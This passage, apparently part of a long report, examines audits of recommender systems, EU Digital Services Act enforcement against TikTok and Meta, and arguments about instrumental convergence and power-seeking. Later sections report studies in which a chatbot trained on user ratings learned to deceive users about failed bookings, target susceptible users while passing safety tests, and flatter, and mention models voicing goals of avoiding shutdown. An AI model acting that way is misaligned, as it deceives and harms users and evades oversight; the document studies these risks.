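Most audits of recommenders record only what an algorithm shows, while a sociotechnical audit also records how people respond to it. In an early trial on targeted adverts, people who were shown adverts meant for somebody else seemed to like them more after a week. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their recommenders, reduce them and pay for a yearly audit. The European Commission has used the Act to get one TikTok product withdrawn, and has accused TikTok and Meta of harmful design. Nobody has yet published evidence that fewer users come to harm as a result.

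### Auditing the algorithm and auditing its users

In an algorithm audit, outsiders vary what goes into a system, record what comes out and compare the results with a legal or ethical standard. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026) used a custom program that scrolled TikTok and recorded the adverts between March and April 2026. The program's accounts had different names, ages and habits, and each had an identical duplicate because TikTok's feed is partly random. This design can show which adverts TikTok delivers to which kind of account, but not how the adverts affect people.

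Auditors can also recruit real users. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, describes both approaches and warns that audit results can be hard to reproduce and may soon be outdated. Recruiting users doesn't by itself show how a feed affects them. Mozilla's RegretsReporter project, for instance, collected problematic YouTube recommendations from volunteers but could not give some of them a different feed and compare the groups.

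In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) propose testing users the way auditors already test algorithms. Auditors expose people to different algorithmic behaviour, then measure how their attitudes and actions change. Under this definition, Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X was also a sociotechnical audit, because they recorded the posts in each feed and surveyed the people they assigned to it.

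### An experiment with swapped adverts

Lam and colleagues tested whether targeted adverts work better than adverts chosen for someone else. They built a browser extension called Intervenr and paid American Chrome users to install it. For the first week, the extension only recorded the adverts on the pages people visited. The researchers then paired participants at random, and for the second week the extension replaced each person's adverts with their partner's.

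Swapping kept the adverts realistic, since a real company had delivered each set to a real person. It also varied the strength of the treatment, because the more two people differed, the less relevant the swapped adverts would be to them.

After each week, participants looked at a display of up to 40 adverts they had received and rated their interest in them from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. They also rated how well the adverts represented them. They then judged up to 24 adverts one at a time, including some from their partner's set and some that had loaded too far down a page for them to see. Of the 402 people who completed sign-up, 244 finished the study. The extension collected more than 500,000 adverts.

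| | Own adverts | Partner's adverts |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the week's adverts | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| Feeling of representation | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| Change in interest from first survey to second | −1.6% | +16.9% |
| Change in representation from first survey to second | +2.0% | +17.7% |

The first two rows compare a person's own adverts in week one with the partner's adverts in week two. Targeting improved people's reactions only from mildly negative to about neutral. Interest fell further among women than among men after the swap, which an audit of the adverts alone could not have shown.

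The last two rows come from the ratings of individual adverts. People rated their partner's adverts more highly after receiving them for a week than they had before. Lam and colleagues conclude that people had begun getting used to the new adverts, and that much of the apparent success of targeting may come from repetition.

### Whether exposure alone changed people's tastes

If they are right, the experiment shifted people's preferences without a sophisticated learning algorithm. The partner was chosen at random, and the extension received no reward when anyone's interest rose. An ordinary targeting system would still get more clicks from such a shift, because people would click more often on adverts they had come to like through repetition.

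The evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence that targeting helps. Every participant went through the swap, so no comparison group kept its own adverts for both weeks. People might have rated unfamiliar adverts more generously in the second survey even without the swap. In the overall statistical model, recognition of adverts differed significantly between the two surveys, but interest and representation did not. The increases appeared in follow-up comparisons.

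The percentages may also exaggerate the change. If one person's rating rises from 2 to 3 and another's falls from 3 to 2, the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is +8%, because the first rating rose by 50% and the second fell by only 33%. Random variation will therefore inflate an average of individual percentage changes, especially when ratings are low, as they were for the partner's adverts.

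A further check gives little support to the idea that seeing an advert made people like it. If it had, participants should have preferred the adverts that had appeared on their screens to those that had loaded out of sight. After the swap, they rated both about equally, with a slight preference for the unseen ones. But the unseen adverts included some of the participants' own, which people liked better, and the published results don't separate those from the partner's. Seeing adverts could also increase interest in a whole type of product, so that someone who sees many for garden tools becomes more interested in other garden tools.

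Lam and colleagues point out that participants probably still saw their own adverts on their phones, which would have weakened any effect. They accept that the effect might level off or reverse after two weeks, and recommend that future audits last at least four weeks. Google's studies of ads blindness, which usually ran for about three months, found that people shown poor adverts became less willing to click. Repetition therefore doesn't reliably make people like what they see, and a three-month swap might have had the opposite result.

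### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act sets extra duties for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook, YouTube and X all qualify.

Under Article 34, these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must consider how the design of their recommenders contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting the recommenders.

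Article 37 requires a yearly audit by an independent firm, which the platform chooses and pays. The firm gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is fully positive, the firm must also recommend changes, and the platform has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. The Act restricts what other work auditors can do for the companies they audit, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

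Article 38 requires each recommender to offer users at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed of followed accounts is one way to comply. Judging by the experiment on X, this option may do little for people a feed has already influenced.

Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Researchers can apply to a national authority for internal data, provided they use it to study systemic risks or the measures against them. This access would let them analyse an experiment a company had already run, but would not entitle them to alter anyone's feed.

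The Commission enforces these duties on the largest platforms. After an investigation it may issue preliminary findings, which are formal accusations rather than verdicts. According to the February 2026 press release on TikTok, reprinted by IT-Online, the company can then examine the investigation files and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious, repeated and lasting the breach was. It can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding.

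### Paying people to watch TikTok

The Commission accepted binding promises from TikTok in its case over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that TikTok launched in France and Spain in April 2024. Users earned points for watching and liking videos, following creators and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched the scheme without first assessing its risks, especially the risk of addiction among children. It opened proceedings on 22 April and threatened to suspend the scheme by emergency order.

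TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August 2024 it promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch a similar scheme to replace them, and the Commission made the promise binding. The case took 105 days.

The TikTok Lite case shows that legal pressure can remove a product quickly. However, the scheme was an addition to the recommender. It paid people to produce more of the engagement that recommenders train on, and TikTok could drop it without changing the recommender's training objective. The Commission also closed the case without deciding whether the rewards had harmed anyone.

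The broader proceedings against TikTok, which ComplexDiscovery dates to 19 February 2024, have been much slower. The Commission opened a similar case about Instagram, Facebook and their effects on minors in May 2024. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (2026), a digital-rights group in Berlin, reports in *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* that the Commission had issued its fifth preliminary finding against TikTok by November 2026. The group complains that TikTok has not yet faced far-reaching consequences, although the Commission already has the power to intervene.

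Several of the findings have little to do with recommendations. A May 2025 finding concerned TikTok's public archive of adverts, and TikTok resolved it with binding commitments that December. In October 2025 the Commission accused both TikTok and Meta of making it too difficult for researchers to obtain public data. If the accusation is true, the companies are obstructing the outside audits that the Act is supposed to encourage. The July 2026 finding, reported in Euronews' *EU finds TikTok failed to keep children's accounts private from adults* (2026), concerned children's privacy.

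### The findings on addictive design

On 6 February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of designing its app in a way that encourages compulsive use. It argued that features such as infinite scroll can put people into "autopilot mode". According to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026), the Commission thought TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission also thought users could dismiss the screen-time reminders too easily, and that parental controls demanded too much time and skill from parents.

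The European Commission said TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks (including at night) and adapting its recommender. The Commission had drawn on TikTok's risk reports, internal data and documents, existing research, and interviews with experts on subjects including behavioural addiction.

TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, 2026). Its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025, which would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

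The Commission made similar accusations against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the features at issue as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission also found that Meta had not done enough to reduce the risks to users' mental health, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Like TikTok, Meta has the right to see the evidence and contest it.

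Most of these features could cause harm without changing anyone's preferences. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the two-part user, infinite scroll and autoplay would raise *p*, the probability that an item keeps someone watching whether or not she wants to stop. This effect requires no learning algorithm, and changing the training horizon wouldn't remove it. The personalised recommender is different because it could combine with the other features. For example, notifications bring people back, and a recommender trained over a long horizon is rewarded for each return visit.

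### The challenge to TikTok's recommender

The European Commission's preliminary finding of 6 November 2026 is about TikTok's recommender itself. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a loop in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this loop harmful when the videos concern subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, particularly for minors and vulnerable adults.

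Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before, and that they knew of no similar enforcement action anywhere (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

The investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and did not break TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" videos and those from the "SkinnyTok" trend. One such video might be harmless, but officials said that hundreds or thousands in a row damage people's well-being. A platform can't solve this problem by deleting bad videos, because the harm comes from the sequence.

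TikTok already had three tools against repetition, and the Commission thinks none of them works well enough. It "disperses" similar videos through the feed, which the Commission calls ineffective. Users can refresh the feed, but this helps only briefly. They can also mark a video as "not interested", but according to the Commission this stops working after a while.

Officials said they had analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts on system design, and had obtained internal documents and data. They had spent two and a half years building their testing tools. They keep the methods secret so that platforms can't prepare for the tests. This is sensible for a regulator, but it also prevents outside researchers from repeating the tests.

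TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026). The findings were still preliminary when the legal researcher Cecilia Isola analysed them on 9 November, and so were the findings on addictive design. Isola had told Stokel-Walker in February that earlier cases had taken a year or more after preliminary findings.

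The public evidence is stronger on what the feed shows than on its effects on people. Counting similar videos is an algorithm audit. Psychiatrists can judge whether long runs of such videos are likely to be harmful, but this is different from comparing people who received them with similar people who did not. The internal data may include such a comparison, but the Commission has not publicly described one.

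The harm the Commission alleges may not involve a preference shift. Someone who already feels low might watch sad videos, receive more of them and feel worse, while her taste in videos stays the same. Or the videos might make her want more sad videos. The Commission's case applies either way, because the Act covers harm to well-being whether or not preferences change.

### What TikTok's own risk report contained

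The Commission said TikTok's risk assessments had already identified some of the problems. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) confirms this from the company's 2025 report. TikTok calls repeated videos on a theme "Concentrated Content". It acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see, that repeated viewing may affect their well-being even if every video follows the rules, and that recommenders may lead people to use the app longer.

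The next step is weaker because TikTok gives a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that includes dangerous challenges and unfavourable comparison with other people as well as rabbit holes. It rates the severity as medium-high and the probability as likely. After taking its safeguards into account, it lowers the overall risk from medium-high to medium. Readers can't tell how much of either rating comes from rabbit holes, or whether the risk is higher for minors than for adults. Isola found little information on what the feed shows people after they watch a first video, such as how often similar videos follow or whether those videos become more extreme.

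TikTok supports the lower rating partly with figures on its removal of videos that break its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But its dispersion system deals with videos that follow the rules. If a teenager's feed contains 100 videos about sadness and two break the rules, TikTok could remove both, for a removal rate of 100%, and leave the other 98. The report also doesn't state how much repetition the dispersion system allows, and TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them rather than by whether the tools improve people's feeds.

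A yearly assessment can therefore identify a risk correctly without showing whether the company has reduced it. This supports the sociotechnical account's emphasis on owners, because TikTok itself found that its feed could narrow and chose the evidence for judging its response. The company may have better data that it did not publish, but Article 35 requires effective measures, and the published figures don't establish that TikTok's are effective.

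### What auditors can see of the training

The loop that the Commission describes would be consistent with either a myopic or a long-horizon recommender. A myopic recommender would show a sad video to a user who had lingered on one, because it predicted that she would linger on another. A long-horizon recommender could have learned to make people sad because sad people keep scrolling. Both could produce the same feed, but only the long-horizon recommender would be choosing videos for their effect on the user.

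To tell the two accounts apart, an auditor would need to know how much each action contributes to the reward, how far ahead the training counts rewards, and how heavily it discounts later ones. The auditor would also need to know how the company decides which version of the recommender to keep. Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed that selecting among short-sighted learners can bring back far-sighted behaviour, so a company could truthfully describe its training as short-sighted while choosing new versions by how many users return next month.

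Bots and browser extensions reveal none of this, because they record only the items on the screen. The Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, but a company can do that without publishing the weights or the time horizon. The Commission can demand much more, including explanations of how a company designs and tests its algorithms. The private auditors under Article 37 are entitled to the data they need, although platforms can remove confidential information from the published audit reports.

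According to Martin, officials in the TikTok case said their testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". Articles 34 and 35 make a company responsible for the risks its system creates, so the Commission does not have to prove that a learning algorithm had an incentive to cause harm or acted on one. This makes enforcement easier, but a final decision against TikTok could leave the dispute between the convergence and sociotechnical accounts unresolved.

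The remedy the Commission wants does concern training signals. According to Martin, it wants TikTok to base recommendations on users' stated wishes instead of interests inferred from behaviour such as viewing time. This addresses the problem Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which a system treats impulses as wishes, but a long-horizon learner could still gain by making users easier to satisfy. Some people may also ask for harmful material; a teenager with an eating disorder, for example, might sincerely request more diet videos.

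Ranking by stated preference also made Twitter users' political feeds more like echo chambers, so a regulator that required such a change would have to check its effects on users as carefully as those of the original feed.

The Commission has already proposed legislation based on this idea. Its KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told reporters that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Its effect would depend largely on how "solely" is interpreted. If a company could comply by adding a survey score with a tiny weight, its recommender would behave almost as before. The rule would also restrict which signals a company uses but not how far ahead it optimises. Isola expects a forthcoming Digital Fairness Act to cover controls for turning off features such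 as autoplay and infinite scroll.

### Finding harm, changing products and reducing harm

Audits are good at finding out what an algorithm shows people, but they have had more mixed success in establishing how it affects them. The EU's findings on TikTok's and Meta's designs are still accusations that the companies can contest. Even a confirmed finding would protect people only if the company changed its product and the change worked.

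There is some evidence that audits change products. Lam and colleagues cite researchers who found that commercial face-recognition systems performed differently by gender and skin tone. In a follow-up study, the same researchers found that the companies they had told about these biases later built less biased products. Face recognition is an easier case than a feed, though. An auditor can run the same photographs through the new version and count the errors, and a company gets a better product by fixing them. A feed that leads users into fewer rabbit holes may earn less, and an auditor can't measure its effect on people with a fixed set of test inputs.

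Among the EU cases on addictive design and recommendations, only the TikTok Lite case has produced a documented and binding change. Users in France and Spain can no longer earn vouchers by watching videos. But the Commission has not published a comparison showing that those users watched less, slept better or were otherwise better off. The later cases have so far produced only preliminary findings, although the Commission could intervene before reaching a final decision.

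How to measure rabbit holes is open to debate. Isola proposes asking whether a safeguard reduces how often, and for how long, people receive successive recommendations whose repetition makes them harmful. This would be much better than counting deleted videos, and auditors could do much of it with bots, but it would still measure exposure rather than harm. If the proportion of teenagers who receive 50 videos about sadness in a week fell from 4% to 1%, most people would expect less harm, but only data about the teenagers themselves could confirm it.

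A sociotechnical audit could in principle supply that data, but the extension that Lam and colleagues built works only in desktop browsers, so it cannot rearrange the feed in TikTok's phone app. Without the company's cooperation, researchers would have to rely on records donated by users or obtained under Article 40. Such records can show which videos each user saw, but a link between sad videos and low mood wouldn't prove that the feed had made people feel worse, because people who already feel low may seek out sad videos.

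TikTok may already have run the necessary experiment. According to an internal review described by Martin and first reported by Bloomberg, the company withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from the company about his death. Comparing the whole control group with other users might show whether the missing safeguard made a difference, which a single case can't show.

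Such a comparison would require TikTok to have assigned people to the control group at random and recorded some measure of their well-being as well as their viewing. It also raises an ethical problem, because the company was withholding a safety measure from people who did not know they were in a test. A regulator could reduce this problem by introducing a required change in stages, with consenting adults and independent researchers, and stopping the comparison as soon as the benefit was clear. The Commission could use its existing powers to demand the results from the control group that TikTok has already created.

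## How far the recommender case supports the instrumental-convergence argument

Recommenders provide good evidence that changing people can be useful to a system scored on engagement. They provide much weaker evidence for the general argument behind the convergence account, that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain influence over people. Most large feeds are optimized for much the same goal, so they offer little evidence about other goals. Because their learners only choose which items to show, they also offer little evidence about whether a system would resist shutdown or gather resources. Experiments on chatbots, which are more capable learners, support some steps of the argument and weaken others.

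### The argument and its premises

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) traces the instrumental-convergence argument to Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, who developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A final goal is something a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is a step towards it. For example, someone who wants to found a hospital and someone who wants to buy a yacht both need money. Bostrom calls an instrumental goal convergent if it helps with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and acquiring resources and information. Tarsney notes that many of these are forms of power.

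Applied to recommenders, the argument has four premises:

- Many different final goals are served by the same few means.
- Influence over people is one of those means.
- A capable enough learner will find ways to influence people and use them.
- Training does not reliably remove this tendency.

The last premise depends partly on Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, roughly that intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. A system could be very good at predicting people without having their welfare as a goal.

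### Useful for clicks, or useful for most goals

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) calls an action instrumental to an objective if it helps achieve that objective, and convergently instrumental if it helps achieve a range of objectives. Most recommender studies show only that influencing users is instrumental to one objective. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated feed could polarise its users and received more reward by doing so, but the reward was always one point per click. Facebook, TikTok and YouTube also rely heavily on engagement, so if all three changed their users in the same way, that would be stronger evidence about the pursuit of engagement than about objectives in general.

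A test of convergence would keep the learner and the users the same and vary the reward. Sparr's master's thesis did this on a small scale, and the learner drove most users to the extremes only when it was rewarded solely for clicks on extreme posts. At Google, a long-run measure of advertising revenue favoured fewer and better adverts. People changed in all these cases, but the direction depended on the objective.

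The cooking habit shows how a particular change in a user differs from general influence over her. After the habit forms, the user wants cooking on 95 visits in 100 and football on five. This works well for a recommender rewarded for all her clicks, but it would sharply lower the reward of one that counts only clicks on football, and it would also lower the reward of one that favors variety. If she instead came to trust the feed so much that she clicked on whatever it offered, almost any reward based on her activity would rise.

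Return visits are the best candidate for a means that recommenders with different goals would share, because a recommender gets no further reward from a user who has left. Russell makes a similar point about survival when he says that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. But return visits are useful only when the reward comes from users' activity. For example, a program rewarded for minimising a site's bandwidth bill would do best if everyone left.

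### What the power-seeking theorems add

Turner and colleagues investigate whether optimisation itself leads to power-seeking or whether people merely imagine that machines would share human ambitions. They consider a system that moves between states, and ask which actions are optimal under most possible reward functions. They define a state's power as roughly the reward an optimal system could get from there, averaged over many reward functions.

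Suppose a system can shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running and choose between two others. Its reward depends only on the final state, and each state's reward is a random value between 0 and 1. Each of the three is equally likely to be the best, so it is optimal to keep running for two-thirds of reward functions. If running led to a choice of nine final states, it would be optimal for nine-tenths. Running is optimal more often because it leaves the system more options, so the system needs no survival instinct to avoid shutdown.

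Recommenders are a poor test of this theorem. The REINFORCE learner at YouTube, for example, nominated videos for other software to rank. It had no direct way to stop engineers from replacing it or to obtain more computing power, so its behaviour could not show whether it would have done either if it could. For the same reason, the lack of such behaviour in feeds is not evidence against the theorem.

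Some of the influence in the recommender studies would even reduce a system's power, as Turner and colleagues define it. A reader who clicks only on panda posts is useful to a system rewarded for clicks, but most other rewards would be harder to obtain from her. A system that kept its options open would leave her tastes broad, especially if they were hard to change back. Turner and colleagues don't discuss this case, but it suggests that a recommender can have a strong incentive to change someone without seeking power in their sense.

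Tarsney accepts that there is some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal can rank all the options a system might face. Knowing that a recommender is rational doesn't tell an engineer whether it will show football or cooking, because neither option clearly gives it more power. The engineer needs to know the reward and click rates. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about systems with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and a news feed is not such a system. Gallow, whose 2024 paper Tarsney discusses, accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them.

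### From a useful means to one that a learner uses

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) argues that Bostrom's definition conflates two claims: that certain things would help achieve many goals, and that many intelligent agents would therefore pursue them. The first can be true without the second. Thorstad's example is that money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Predictions of catastrophe need a stronger claim, that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticised the mathematical arguments.

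Recommender researchers, including Krueger and colleagues, similarly distinguish an incentive that exists from one that a learner pursues. In several simulations, learners have pursued the incentive to change users, but no experiment on a live feed has shown a learner doing so.

Thorstad's bank example fits recommenders badly. A person has other values that compete with the wish for money, but a feed that maximises a weighted sum of clicks has no competing aim unless someone adds one. Thorstad gives watch time as an example of a simple instruction that can badly misstate what people want, but he doubts that more capable systems will need such crude instructions. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and explained why. If he is right, evidence from recommenders overstates the danger from more capable systems because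 recommenders are simple.

The experiments on training methods give less support to the premise that training doesn't remove the tendency. Carroll and colleagues' penalty, myopic training, path-specific objectives and MONA each worked in at least some tests. For recommenders, the main obstacles may be that people's original preferences are hard to estimate and that companies are reluctant to lose engagement. That reluctance is one of the causes the sociotechnical account emphasises.

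### Who is responsible for what an algorithm learns

An incentive exists only in relation to some measure of success, and people choose that measure. Facebook's staff set the weight on reshares, and YouTube's engineers chose which rewards to count and over how many hours. Managers then decided to deploy these systems and keep them running.

Proponents of the sociotechnical account therefore object to talk of what an algorithm "wants". Chan and colleagues cite several such critics, including Leufer, who describes AI agency as a myth that masks human agency, and Johnson and Verdicchio, who warn of "sociotechnical blindness", the belief that AI systems took their current form without human intervention. Someone who believes that an algorithm decided to polarise its users may never ask who set the weights, who saw the test results or who profited.

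This objection is persuasive about responsibility, and the Digital Services Act also holds platforms responsible for the risks of their recommenders. Researchers can accept the objection with little change to their argument, because an incentive, as they use the term, does not imply that a system has desires.

But people who choose a system's objective don't necessarily choose how the system pursues it. The company whose Chinese video app promoted bedtime reminders did not intend to increase late-night viewing. Johnson and Verdicchio say that designers control the behaviour of the artefacts they build, but Chan and colleagues think this is untrue of many learning systems. A company can be fully responsible for an effect that none of its employees planned or understood.

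### A company as an outer selection loop

Companies often improve a feed by testing several versions on random groups of users and keeping the one that performs best. If they judge the versions by retention, meaning how many users keep coming back, this process resembles the population-based training that made short-sighted learners far-sighted in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. A company could similarly restore an incentive that short-sighted training had hidden. Krueger and colleagues warn that seemingly innocuous changes to an algorithm can reveal hidden incentives, but extending their results to companies is an inference, because computer programs did the selecting in their experiments.

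Suppose a company with a myopic ranking model tests a small bonus for cooking posts. The original version always shows football and gets 60 clicks per 100 visits. With the bonus, the feed shows cooking on 10 visits in 100 and gets 58 clicks per 100 visits, so a myopic learner would reject the change. But if cooking gradually becomes a habit and users who get the bonus version visit 5% more often, they produce 60.9 clicks for every 60 from the other group. The company keeps the bonus because retention and total clicks have both risen, even if nobody there knows that the feed has changed users' habits.

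This can happen only if the versions differ in some way that changes users and the test lasts long enough for that change to improve the version's results. The feature that changes users must also carry over to later versions. Population-based training copies a learner's parameters, whereas a company might discard its model's parameters and retrain from scratch. It would probably keep the code, the reward and the scoring formula, so a cooking bonus in the formula would remain.

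Some companies, including YouTube, already select versions in roughly this way. Each gain is usually tiny, but if a company made 100 changes a year and each raised retention by 0.1%, retention would rise by about 10.5%. If a fifth of that rise came from changing users' tastes, those changes in taste would raise retention by about 2% a year, even though no single test had shown a large effect. Nobody outside these companies knows the real fraction, and it could be zero.

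Kasirzadeh and Evans's test for exploitation also applies to a company if we ask whether it would have kept a different version had recommendations not affected users' preferences. In the example it would have, because without the habit the version with the bonus gets 58 clicks and the other version gets 60.

A company could weaken the loop by reassigning every user to a random version each day. The extra visits from the cooking habit would then be spread across all the versions, so the bonus would no longer have an advantage. Krueger and colleagues' context swapping relies on the same idea. But daily reassignment would also hide the long-run benefits of treating users well, so Google could not have discovered the value of better adverts this way.

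This explanation is compatible with both accounts. Selecting for a simple measure can produce influence that nobody intended, as the convergence account predicts. But the optimiser is partly an organisation, and its managers can change the measure, how long the tests run or the rule for choosing a winner.

### Agency as a matter of degree

Chan and colleagues try to join the two views by treating agency as a matter of degree. They list four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. The table applies their list to two kinds of feed.

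| Characteristic | Myopic feed | Long-horizon feed |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification (designers leave open how to reach the goal) | The model learns which items draw a response | The model also learns which sequences of items pay off later |
| Directness of impact (no human steps in) | High, since software selects the items | The same |
| Goal-directedness (the system acts as if it had a measurable objective) | Immediate engagement | Engagement over a longer period |
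| Long-term planning (decisions depend on one another over time) | Little or none | Hours, days or longer |

Chan and colleagues don't consider a factory robot an agent, even though it can work for long periods without an operator, because it affects only the product it was built to make. A long-horizon feed has more agency because its designers don't specify how it should raise engagement and its choices affect people in many ways. Even a simple predictive algorithm can gain agency if its training leads it to shift users' interests.

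Chan and colleagues, writing in 2023, then explain why companies would build such systems anyway. More agentic software needs less human labour and can find solutions that people would miss, so its owners may earn more than their competitors. Researchers gain prestige from building it, and few rules restricted it at the time. Harm can also be delayed and spread over many small decisions, which makes it easy to overlook. Their example is a single rent-setting algorithm that may have contributed to higher rents across the United States.

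Their remedies address both the software and its owners. They suggest that regulators bar systems above some level of agency from fields such as health care and criminal justice. They also discuss "reward reports" that document what a system appears to optimise. A reward report for a feed would be more useful if it also covered how the company selects new versions.

The framework explains how technical and commercial causes can reinforce each other, but it doesn't measure how much each contributes to the harm. Facebook's heavy weighting of reshares spread misinformation, and this didn't require long-term planning. A rule that limits systems based only on their agency might therefore restrict a carefully designed feed that plans over a long horizon, while allowing a carelessly designed one that optimizes only for short-term results.

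Chan and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues, which found that more reinforcement learning could make a language model more likely to express goals such as gaining wealth or persuading its operator not to shut it off. This is early evidence of goals that cannot be detected from a recommender's feed, and it supports the convergence account more directly than anything a recommender has done. However, Chan and colleagues caution that expressing a goal is different from pursuing it.

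### Chatbots that singled out susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a language model learns from users' ratings, much as a recommender learns from clicks. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, then ran the next round with the updated model.

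Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful desires, such as taking drugs, when users asked for support with them, and to leave out the dangers when users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time. When users asked it to book a ticket with a tool that always failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded. When they asked political questions, it learned to agree strongly with extreme views.

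The researchers then made only some of the users in the first situation "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The rest rated such replies poorly. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encourage their harmful desires, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, an audit of 50 randomly chosen users would include one gameable user on average, and could easily include none. The trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

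Two safeguards worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. The researchers also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

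These results support two premises of the convergence account, since the learner found harmful means that nobody had specified and training against them did not reliably remove them. They also weaken Thorstad's reassurance about capable models. Before the new training, Llama had behaved well in almost all of these situations, apart from some of its advice on harmful actions. When the researchers let a trained model reason before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's good. A model that can explain what is wrong with an action may still learn to take it.

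The results do not support the expectation that harm grows with the horizon. The conversations about harmful desires had only one reply, so the model was optimizing for immediate approval. When the researchers tried horizons of up to 10 steps, harm did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. They suspect their long-horizon training was too unstable to reveal the effect.

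The model also mostly exploited susceptibilities that users already had. The advice task came closest to changing users, because the chatbot made them more likely to take a harmful action and their later ratings then rose. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, and none of the experiments involved real users. The sociotechnical account also applies, because a company must first decide to train on users' ratings. Companies like using these ratings because they are free to collect and fit the companies' commercial interests.

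OpenAI made such a decision with real users. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become too flattering. In early May the company said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that kept flattery in check. Users who tried the update in tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

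The model's training supports the convergence account, because a reward for approval contributed to flattery that the company didn't want. Its release and withdrawal support the sociotechnical account, because OpenAI's staff gave more weight to favourable user tests than to their testers' doubts, then withdrew the model within days of a public outcry. The case also shows how a company can choose a version of a model because users approve of it. But it doesn't show that the model planned ahead or that users' preferences changed.

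### How much influence a chatbot can gain

A learner has less to gain from influencing people if they are hard to influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

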